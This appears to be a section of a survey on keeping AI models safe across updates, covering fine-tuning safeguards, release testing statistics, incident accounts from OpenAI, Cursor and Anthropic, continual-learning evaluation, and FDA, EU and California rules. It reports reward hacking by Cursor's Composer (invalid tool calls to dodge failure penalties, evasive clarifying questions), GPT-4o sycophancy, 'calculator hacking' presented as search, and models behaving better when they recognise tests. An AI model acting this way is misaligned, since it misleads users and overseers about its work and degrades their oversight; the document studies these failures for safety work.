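Several methods from 2026 also restrict updates to language models, but they estimate what is safe instead of proving it. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's weights before and after safety training to find directions associated with safety, then moves a finished LoRA update closer to them. According to the paper, removing everything outside those directions, as some earlier methods do, can also remove what the model learned about its task. In the paper's tests with adversarial training data, the correction greatly reduced the rate of harmful answers and kept most of the gain on the task.

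*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead removes the parts of each training step that conflict with a small set of safety directions, and reports almost complete recovery of safety on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. Such methods may still be vulnerable to the gradual drift towards sensitive directions that Springer and colleagues describe. A proof for a whole box avoids this weakness because it covers every point in the box, whatever path training takes within it.

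Other researchers try to protect the weights that matter for safety. They often call these weights a "safety region", but the term refers to a list of weights, not a set of values proved to be safe. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested four methods for finding these regions, using ten sets of dangerous requests. They couldn't reproduce the published results of one method, which selects whole layers. For the other three, the weights found in all ten regions usually made up 28–72% of those found in any of them, but only 1% in the worst case. The overlap fell further when they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary questions.

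Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost nothing in common, so these methods find something real. Li and colleagues also measured overlap, not how well freezing each region protects a model. Still, a developer who freezes the weights found with one set of requests has little reason to think they include all the weights that matter for another set.

Stating a requirement as a formula doesn't turn it into a guarantee either. *SafeAnchor* (2026) requires a model's safety score to stay within a small tolerance of the original after every update:

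S(θ_t) ≥ (1 − ε)S(θ₀).

Here S is a score for the current model, and the formula does not bound S for every set of weights an update might reach.

A model can also meet a limit on its average loss of safety while getting worse on a substantial share of prompts, as *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves. If the limit is 0.1, for example, a fifth of the prompts could each get worse by 0.5. The paper proposes limiting the chance of a large loss instead.

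A proof for a full language model would be difficult because the bounds for deep networks are loose and a dangerous answer is hard to define. With LoRA, clamping each entry of the combined change BA also usually means the change no longer has low rank, so the developer could not store it as a small adapter.

Someone also has to enforce the limits. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could let customers fine-tune a model while guaranteeing that it keeps its original behaviour. This could work if the publisher runs the training, but people who download the weights can skip the clamping. Anyone with the new weights and the box can check whether the weights comply by comparing the numbers, without a new proof. An auditor who can't see the weights has to rely on samples of the model's behaviour. *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu,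 2026) studies how to estimate a property such as fairness between groups from as few labelled cases as possible when the owner may change the model strategically.

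## Testing updates before and after release

No proof or proven limit yet covers what a large language model writes, so companies that update one rely on testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual stages of a ChatGPT update. The company runs the new version on fixed test suites, including safety tests, has in-house experts talk to it, and then tries it on a small share of users. If the results look good, the company releases the update to everyone. It then watches for problems and returns to the old version if it finds a serious one.

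| Stage | What it can detect | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test suite | Lower scores on known tasks, and negative flips if testers compare versions case by case | Rare faults, and faults nobody wrote a test for |
| Expert trial | Odd behaviour that no score measures | Rare faults |
| Trial on a share of users | Changes in what users do and how they rate answers | Harm that users like or don't notice |
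| Wider release and monitoring | Rare faults, and faults in unusual uses | Faults that nobody reports or measures |
| Return to the old version | Whether the update caused the problem | Faults that the old version shares |

### How much a clean test record proves

The 299 error-free cases that put an error rate below 1% are one instance of a general rule. A version with failure rate p passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible:

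p ≈ 3/n.

An updated model that passes all of 1,000 tests has a failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. For a chatbot that answers a million questions a day, a 0.3% failure rate would still mean 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take three million tests without a failure. These bounds assume that the tests resemble real questions.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that passes a test once may fail it later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without any tricks to get around their safety training. When the models gave one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. In 10,000 random answers per request, Llama gave at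 least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. A developer who compares two versions of a model on one answer per question could miss a difference in how often they give rare harmful answers.

Drawing 10,000 answers for every question is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead sample from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model and correct for the difference:

rate ≈ average of h(x) · p(x)/q(x).

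Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the real model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the unsafe copy's. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful, and each is 5,000 times less likely to come from the real model. The estimated rate is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. In the researchers' tests, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The tests also showed that harmless rewording of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so a developer would need estimates for many wordings.

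*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from a small set of test queries to the much larger number a model receives in use. Its forecasts assume that users keep asking the same kinds of question, but an update that gives the model new abilities may change what they ask.

### An update that trial users liked

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed its tests, but the company had to reverse it within days because it made the model sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* explains sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

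OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Testing each change alone could not have shown their combined effect.

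The release tests did not cover sycophancy, and the trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. Willison (2025), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be giving automated tests and the user trial more weight than its experts' doubts. That mistake is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI doesn't report how often its experts have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can tell how many good releases a stricter rule would have blocked.

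A larger user trial would probably not have helped. OpenAI's trials use thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them, so the trial partly measured whether the training had worked. The 3/n rule has the same weakness, because it counts only failures that the test can detect.

OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests and promised to let behaviour problems block a release even when the trial results look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

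### Replaying old conversations

A company can test a new version on real conversations before release to look for faults nobody has thought of. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer from each and has the new model write its own. An automated audit searches these answers for new kinds of misbehaviour, and grader models count the known kinds to forecast how often they will occur after release. OpenAI later repeats the count on real traffic to check the forecasts.

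In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. In 13 comparisons where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

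The method was less useful when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a simple forecast of "same rate as last time" on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. Its worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software, which they expect to reduce.

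Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 99–100% of those from ordinary test suites, 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Old conversations may also differ from those people will have with the new model, and replaying a single answer will miss harm that builds up over a long exchange. The method might have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but only if the audit had treated pleasant answers as a possible fault.

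Outside auditors have no access to private conversations, so Williams, Sheahan and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still low enough for a rough independent check.

### The goblin habit

Some faults are too mild to fail any test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such fault across several models. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar. OpenAI checked which expressions the model overused and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming, but the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4.

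This time, OpenAI compared different groups of responses. ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the one called "Nerdy" accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent with that personality as without it. An average over all users would have hidden most of this difference.

The cause was a reward meant to make the Nerdy personality playful. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. OpenAI applied the reward only when the personality was switched on, but during training the habit of mentioning these creatures grew by nearly the same proportion when the personality was off. OpenAI also used some of the model's own answers as training data, which could reinforce the habit.

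OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 did. The company had to add an instruction to its coding tool telling the model to avoid mentioning goblins.

Restoring an old version would not have solved this problem, because the older models had the habit too, and their answers could pass it on through the training data. Mentioning goblins is mostly harmless, but a habit of overstating certainty could spread the same way and be much harder to notice than an unusual word.

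### Small losses that add up

Comparing each version only with the previous one can allow performance to decline over many updates. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated this problem, which drug researchers call bio-creep, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured a model's sensitivity (the share of ill people it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it clears). One rule allowed a new version to be up to 5 percentage points worse than the previous one on either measure if it was better on the other.

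In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating which measure fell. Every update satisfied the rule, but both measures had fallen by 1.25 points after two updates and by 12.5 points after 20. The second update would have failed a comparison with the original version because it scored lower on both measures.

If developers compare each update only with the original model, a model that has improved a lot can lose most of its gains and still pass. Feng and colleagues therefore require each version to pass against every version approved before it. They also limit the total chance of error across a series of tests, because a 5% chance of approving a bad update in each test would let through about one in 20 bad updates.

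This protection can slow good updates. In a simulation where the proposed versions went through periods of improvement and decline, comparing only with the last version gave the best average performance, because the tests for this comparison were easier to pass. The main simulations also assumed the patients stayed the same, so a hospital that changes its scanner would need fresh data for the comparisons.

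### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, releases updates far more often than OpenAI did with GPT-4o. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) explains how the company trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions, turns their reactions into rewards and updates all the weights. It then runs the new version on its test suites and releases it if the scores haven't dropped significantly.

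In a user trial of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give margins of error for these gains.

They also report two ways Composer exploited its reward. At first, the training process discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, so it avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting those requests as failures.

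The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. This was harder to see, since a question can be reasonable in any one conversation. The fault was visible only in the share of responses that contained edits, which fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

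Test suites may not cover such behaviour well. Cursor says in *Composer 2.5*, a later account of the model, that existing benchmarks measure communication style and effort poorly.

One release every five hours would make 24 × 365/5 = 1,752 releases a year. Suppose the tests have a 0.1% chance of missing a serious fault in each release, and the chances are independent. The chance of at least one such fault in a year is

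1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵² ≈ 83%.

To keep that chance at 5%, the company would have to reduce the risk per release to about 1 in 34,000. With five releases a year, a 0.1% risk per release gives a yearly chance of only 0.5%.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to Cursor, because a five-hour update probably changes less than one that takes months, so it may carry less risk. Faults in different updates are also unlikely to be independent, since a gap in the test suite can let the same kind of fault through repeatedly. A year without any serious fault is then more likely than if faults were independent, but a year that does have them tends to have more.

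The amount of testing also grows with the number of releases. To show with 95% confidence that a serious failure occurs less than once in 10,000 cases, developers must run 30,000 tests on each version without seeing one. With a release every five hours, that comes to about 53 million tests a year.

### Whether frequent small releases are safer

The argument for frequent releases is that a fault does less harm if the company quickly reverses the update that caused it. Suppose a fault affects one in 10,000 conversations in a service that handles a million a day. It causes about 21 failures if it lasts five hours and 3,400 if it lasts 34 days. Small releases can also make a fault's cause easier to find. If OpenAI had released the changes in its GPT-4o update one at a time, it might have seen which one made the model sycophantic.

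Jackson and colleagues add that cheating is harder to hide from real users than from a simulated test, so each attempt works like a bug report. Fast releases also let Cursor train the model on answers from its current version or a very recent one. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggest that this reduces forgetting.

All of this depends on noticing faults quickly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes in spring 2026 that made its coding tool worse. They affected settings and surrounding software, not the model's weights.

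| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| Faulty deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The faulty deletion got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The instruction to write shorter answers passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them. Because the changes affected different users at different times, the complaints seemed to be about a general, inconsistent decline. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported them on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic published its explanation.

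A company that released a version every five hours would release about 19 more in four days and 163 more in 34 days. It would then have to find the fault among these versions or discard it along with all the later improvements.

A fault can also be too rare for a small trial to detect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes an error that initially sent 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers, starting on 5 August 2025. Suppose users complain about 5% of normal answers and 50% of affected ones. The error would then raise the complaint rate only from 5% to 5.36%. A trial would need about 60,000 answers in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. It would need more if the same users were affected repeatedly, as they were here.

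The error went unnoticed until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made it worse. At its peak on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Frequent releases work well for handling faults that annoy users at once and do no lasting harm, such as a coding assistant that makes broken requests, but poorly for harm that users enjoy, that builds up slowly or that nobody can reverse. After the problems in 2026, Anthropic decided to slow some releases. Changes that might make the model less capable now get broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release.

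### Systems that keep learning

Cursor still tests each version before release, but a system that learns continuously from each user may have no separate versions to test. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a coding assistant whose users sometimes object when it refuses a request. Many of them have legitimate reasons, so the assistant learns to refuse less often. After six months, it is no longer the system that was originally tested for safety, even though nobody has attacked it.

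Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, argue that evaluators should study the path such a system may take as well as its starting point. They distinguish three levels of continual learning by where the system keeps what it learns:

- At level 1, the system learns from earlier messages in a conversation and loses this when the conversation ends.
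- At level 2, it saves information in an external store, such as a chatbot's memory, and uses it in later conversations.
- At level 3, it changes its own weights or other parameters.

The probability of an output can be written as p(· | z, x), where x is the input and z is the system's current state, including its memories and weights. An ordinary release test measures behaviour only in the initial state. If a million users had their own copies, those copies would soon reach too many other states to test.

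Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a sandbox and a monitor. In the sandbox, many copies of the system learn from long series of real or simulated interactions. Evaluators pause the learning at intervals and test each copy's abilities and tendencies to see how ordinary use or an attack could change the system. The monitor is trained on records from the sandbox and predicts how a deployed copy will change, so someone can step in early.

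They concede that both tools could fail. The monitor works only if similar states develop in similar ways. If a tiny difference between two copies doubles with every session, it grows about a thousandfold in 10 sessions and a millionfold in 20, and long-range prediction becomes hopeless, as it does for the weather. Finding two copies that diverge would prove that this problem exists, but testing can't rule it out, however many copies stay similar. The sandbox may also miss some of the states a system can settle into. For example, a chatbot might grow more agreeable because its user rewards agreement, which then brings more reward.

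These are arguments by analogy, and how often either problem occurs in real systems is an open question. ETA and other adapting image models collapsed in long runs, which suggests the concern is reasonable.

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that existing filters on a model's outputs may not be enough, because a system could develop abilities or tendencies that the filters were not designed to catch. They would prefer developers to choose learning methods that are easier to evaluate. A system could stop learning before its behaviour becomes too hard to predict, or pause and restore an earlier state when a monitor raises an alarm. RDumb does a simple version of this by resetting the model on a fixed schedule.

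The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a system may drift from its tested state and re-evaluating it whenever it reaches that limit. The limit would have to apply to changes in behaviour, since Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of a weight change predicts forgetting poorly. A system that learns from everything it processes could also learn to recognise and pass repeated tests. Evaluators can avoid this by testing a copy and then deleting it.

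Memories stored as text, like the external stores of facts, are easy to read and delete, but they still make testing harder. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that an assistant's memory after months of work reflects a long chain of connected events, and that evaluators would struggle to invent a realistic equivalent before release.

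## Rules for changing an approved system

Makers of medical devices and aircraft components often need outside approval, which covers a particular version of the product. Any rule about updates therefore has to define when a changed system still counts as the approved one. If the rule treats every retrained model as a new product, makers will leave their models unchanged even as they become less accurate, but if it allows almost any change without a new approval, the original approval will cover systems that nobody has assessed.

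Existing rules for changing an approved system use different criteria, such as whether the maker described the change in advance, whether the system's purpose changed, or how much computation the change took.

### Transfer assurance

*Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes redoing only the parts of an assurance case that a change affects. It builds on AMLAS, a University of York method for making the safety case for a machine-learning component. AMLAS has six stages, covering the component's role in the wider system, its requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. A developer who retrains a model would currently have to repeat all six.

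The process starts before release, when developers go through the assurance case, find the assumptions it depends on, and build a monitor for each one that could become false. For example, a speech recogniser trained on adult voices needs a monitor that detects other voices. In another example, a classifier is 87% accurate, and its developers assume in the safety case that it will encounter a certain kind of object once every ten hours. At that rate, it makes a mistake about once every 77 hours. If it starts to encounter the object every hour, it makes a mistake about every eight hours, even though the model has not changed. A monitor that counts how often the classifier reports the object would detect the increase.

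Monitors rarely have access to the right answer, so Picardi and colleagues suggest ways to infer it. If a car detects a 30 mph sign while its GPS places it on a British motorway, it has probably misread the sign. A pedestrian who vanishes between two video frames points to a fault in the car's vision system. Mammograms allow fewer such checks, but a monitor could at least read the make of scanner from the image file.

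When a monitor raises an alarm, or a developer wants to improve the model, people assess how the change affects the safety case. Picardi and colleagues don't expect software to do this, because it requires understanding the case and why each monitor exists. The assessors may decide that retraining is unnecessary. For example, a hospital could send images from the new scanner only to radiologists and narrow the safety case to cover only the old scanner.

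If the model needs retraining, the developers choose a method that limits how much they must reassess. They might freeze most of the layers and collect a small set of new images. They would have to justify the new data and labels, but they might not have to repeat the work on the old data or the frozen layers. Finally, they update the safety case and the monitors, and release both with the new model.

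There is no direct evidence yet that this works. Picardi and colleagues give illustrations but no trial on a real system, and they say they do not yet have a strategy for the last step, partial assurance of a model trained in increments. They also observe that nobody may be able to predict how a small change in the training data will affect a model, which makes it hard to know which parts of the case are safe to leave unchanged.

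How much evidence carries over depends on which layers change. If developers retrain only the last layer, test results about the features still hold. If a new scanner requires changes to the first layers, the developers could reuse their records of how they collected and labelled the old data, but not their tests of the model.

### The FDA's change control plans

US regulators have a more developed answer, at least on paper. The FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker generally has to apply again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, however, US law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance as part of a change control plan. These plans are optional, FDA staff explained in a webinar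 on the agency's *Final Guidance* (2025).

The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), came out in August 2025. It has the same three parts as the FDA's December 2024 version:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It also states how often the maker expects to make changes, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every device will get the same ones.
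- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the results each change must achieve.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

When the maker later wants to change the device, it can record the change and release it if the plan lists that change and the maker has followed the protocol and met its targets. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, which in most cases means a new submission. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission too.

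One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The plan allows the maker to retrain the model and release the new version if it raises fewer false alarms and its sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. In a second version of the example, the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to advertise this, but the plan contains no method for testing predictions, so the maker needs a new submission.

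In another example, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. The plan lists this change, but the maker has to use a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That also requires a new submission, whatever the test results.

A plan can cover a new scanner. In one FDA example, software checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays, and its maker uses a plan to extend it to more X-ray machines. The mammogram model's maker could do the same if it had anticipated the new scanner. But a plan can't cover a new intended use, and the FDA recommends that it include only a few specific changes that the maker can test.

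The FDA will also consider plans in which software updates the model automatically or adapts it differently at each hospital. It suggests setting boundaries on automatic updates, and one boundary could be a region of weights that has been proven safe. It also recommends telling users what has changed and how well the new version performs, which makes updates somewhat less opaque.

If the intensive-care plan sets targets only for false alarms and overall sensitivity, it does not directly limit negative flips. But comparing each version with the original device stops small losses from adding up, which was the danger in Feng and colleagues' simulations.

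### How the plans have fared

Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports a study by Dabek and colleagues of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The public documents for 72% of those plans covered all four elements the researchers looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users.

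*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found a higher share for 2024 alone, 16.7% (28 of 168 devices). That study counted a different set of devices, so the two figures don't show a trend.

The number of plans doesn't show whether the updates made under them were safe. The FDA's adverse event database is of limited help because, as *AEGIS* points out, a gradual decline in accuracy is not a reportable event. *AEGIS* also notes that makers generally lock their models after authorisation.

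At least one paper describes in detail an update made under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) covers the second version of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a form of lung scarring, from CT scans. The maker added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its output with the original network's. When the lung capacity is missing, the system uses the old version alone.

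The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference | 95% range for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points | −1.2 to +9.1 |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points | −0.5 to +3.7 |

The plan required evidence that neither measure had fallen by more than 10 points, and the new version passed easily. We can also calculate the negative flips from the published figures. Version 1 was right about 222 patients, version 2 was right about 228, and they disagreed on ten, so version 2 must have corrected eight errors and introduced two, a negative flip rate of 0.9%.

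This is a good result for one cautious update, but it shows little about how strict the plan was. A true fall in sensitivity from 41% to 35% would also have been within the margin. The maker tested the new version on the same 300 patients it had used to get the first version authorised. This makes the comparison fair, but if the maker keeps using them for later versions, it will gradually select models that happen to suit those patients. Some of the researchers work for the maker.

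### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants and many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification.

Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. A change planned in that assessment therefore doesn't count, much like a change covered by an FDA predetermined change control plan. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 43(4) adds that changes to the system and its performance don't count if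 the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

Under Article 15, providers of systems that keep learning must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. Suppose a hospital's model flags pneumonia patients for intensive care, the treatment saves them, and the model then trains on their records. It could learn that such patients are at low risk and stop flagging them. This is the asthma problem from Caruana and colleagues' data, except that here the model's own outputs cause it.

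*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes for the exemption to apply. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) adds that providers can therefore choose strategically how broad to make the first assessment. The European Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

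Schnurr considers a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer starts using the software to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the retailer only retrains the model each year on recent applications and its accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version. It depends partly on what the first assessment anticipated.

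A second case shows a gap that better definitions might not close. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and system C uses that estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm on the ward afterwards. A's vendor recalibrates it under an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose C monitors patients more closely if their estimated risk is above 10%, and the update lowers one patient's estimate from 12% to 9%. C now waits longer before sounding an alarm for that patient, though nobody has changed C. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, but the hospital's combined system behaves differently.

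### Which EU duties apply now

These rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules will apply to medical devices from August 2028.

European medical device law already applies, however, and it can also require a new assessment after a significant change. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) write in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell models that stay fixed. In December 2025 the Commission proposed adding change control plans to that law. Freyer and colleagues welcome this but argue that the plans would help only with changes the maker can anticipate. A diagnostic model that keeps learning from new patients may change in ways that nobody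 could have listed in advance.

### Fine-tuning someone else's general-purpose model

Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had separate duties, including documenting the model and summarising its training data. A company that fine-tunes another company's model takes on such duties only if it becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this happens when the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original.

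The threshold is based on the idea that this much training probably makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (its potential for large-scale harm). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, if the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses one-third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and one-third of 10²³ for others.

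A company that becomes a provider by changing a model usually has to document only its own changes. If the model is one with systemic risk, the company must meet all the duties for providers of such models, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

The threshold doesn't apply to the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that any further training by that provider, before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle. Under this reading, OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o would not have created a new model. A provider must still keep its documentation up to date.

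### California and the developers' own policies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer's later fine-tuning counts towards that total. The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The largest developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

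The law does not define "substantially modified". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide what counts, so two companies could treat the same update differently and both comply.

Developers' policies have tended to link renewed testing to growth in capability. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for better training methods. Under its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these policies. OpenAI's April 2025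 framework also covers incremental updates that bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

A time limit is useful because it catches small changes that add up, but six months is long for a company that updates often. At Cursor's pace of one version every five hours, a six-month limit would allow about 880 updates between assessments.

### Aviation and learning in operation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, so it provides no route to approval for a model that keeps learning in flight. Retraining on the ground is a change to the design. European rules class such a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on reliability, operating characteristics or other matters that affect airworthiness, and as major otherwise.

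When the weights are frozen, the assurance evidence continues to apply to the version in use, but the model can't adapt to a new camera or an unfamiliar airport until its maker has tested an update and had it approved.

A similar restriction would be much harder to enforce for general-purpose models. Wilf-Townsend (2025) points out in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that rules such as the AI Act and SB 53 use training compute to decide which models to regulate. If each user's copy can gain abilities after release, training compute becomes a poorer basis for that decision.

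Wilf-Townsend also describes a problem of responsibility. In one example, a developer trains a model not to discriminate, a software company adapts it for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use gradually makes it discriminate. The agent caused the change but may be unable to detect it, and the developer, who has the expertise, no longer controls the model. Regulators could monitor each copy, though some privacy would be lost, or limit how developers let their models learn.

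### One small fine-tune under each rule

Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 everyday instructions, which raised its rate of harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4%. A good test of these rules is how they would apply to a company that did the same by accident and built the resulting model into a product.

| Rule | Would it catch the change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer assurance | Probably | Any retraining leads to an impact assessment, but the assessors must think of refusals |
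| FDA, change not in the plan | Yes, if the maker recognises the effect | The change could significantly affect a medical device's safety |
| FDA, change in the plan | Only if the protocol tests refusals | Meeting the plan's targets is enough |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Possibly, from December 2027 or August 2028 | The change must be unplanned and affect compliance or purpose |
| EU threshold for general-purpose models | No | The fine-tune uses far too little computation |
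| SB 53 | No | The model is far below 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers' capability triggers | No | The model has become less safe, not more capable |
| Aviation guidance | Yes, for a model in an aircraft | New weights are a change to the frozen model |

The EU threshold is nowhere near. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per weight per token. If the 100 examples have 200 tokens each and the company trains on them three times, the total is

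6 × 8 billion × 60,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁵ operations.

Even the lower fallback threshold, one-third of 10²³, is more than ten million times as high. SB 53 would not cover the company even if it had fine-tuned a frontier model, because the law applies to developers that have themselves used that much computation. If the frontier model's own developer had made the change, the answer would depend on its definition of "substantially modified".

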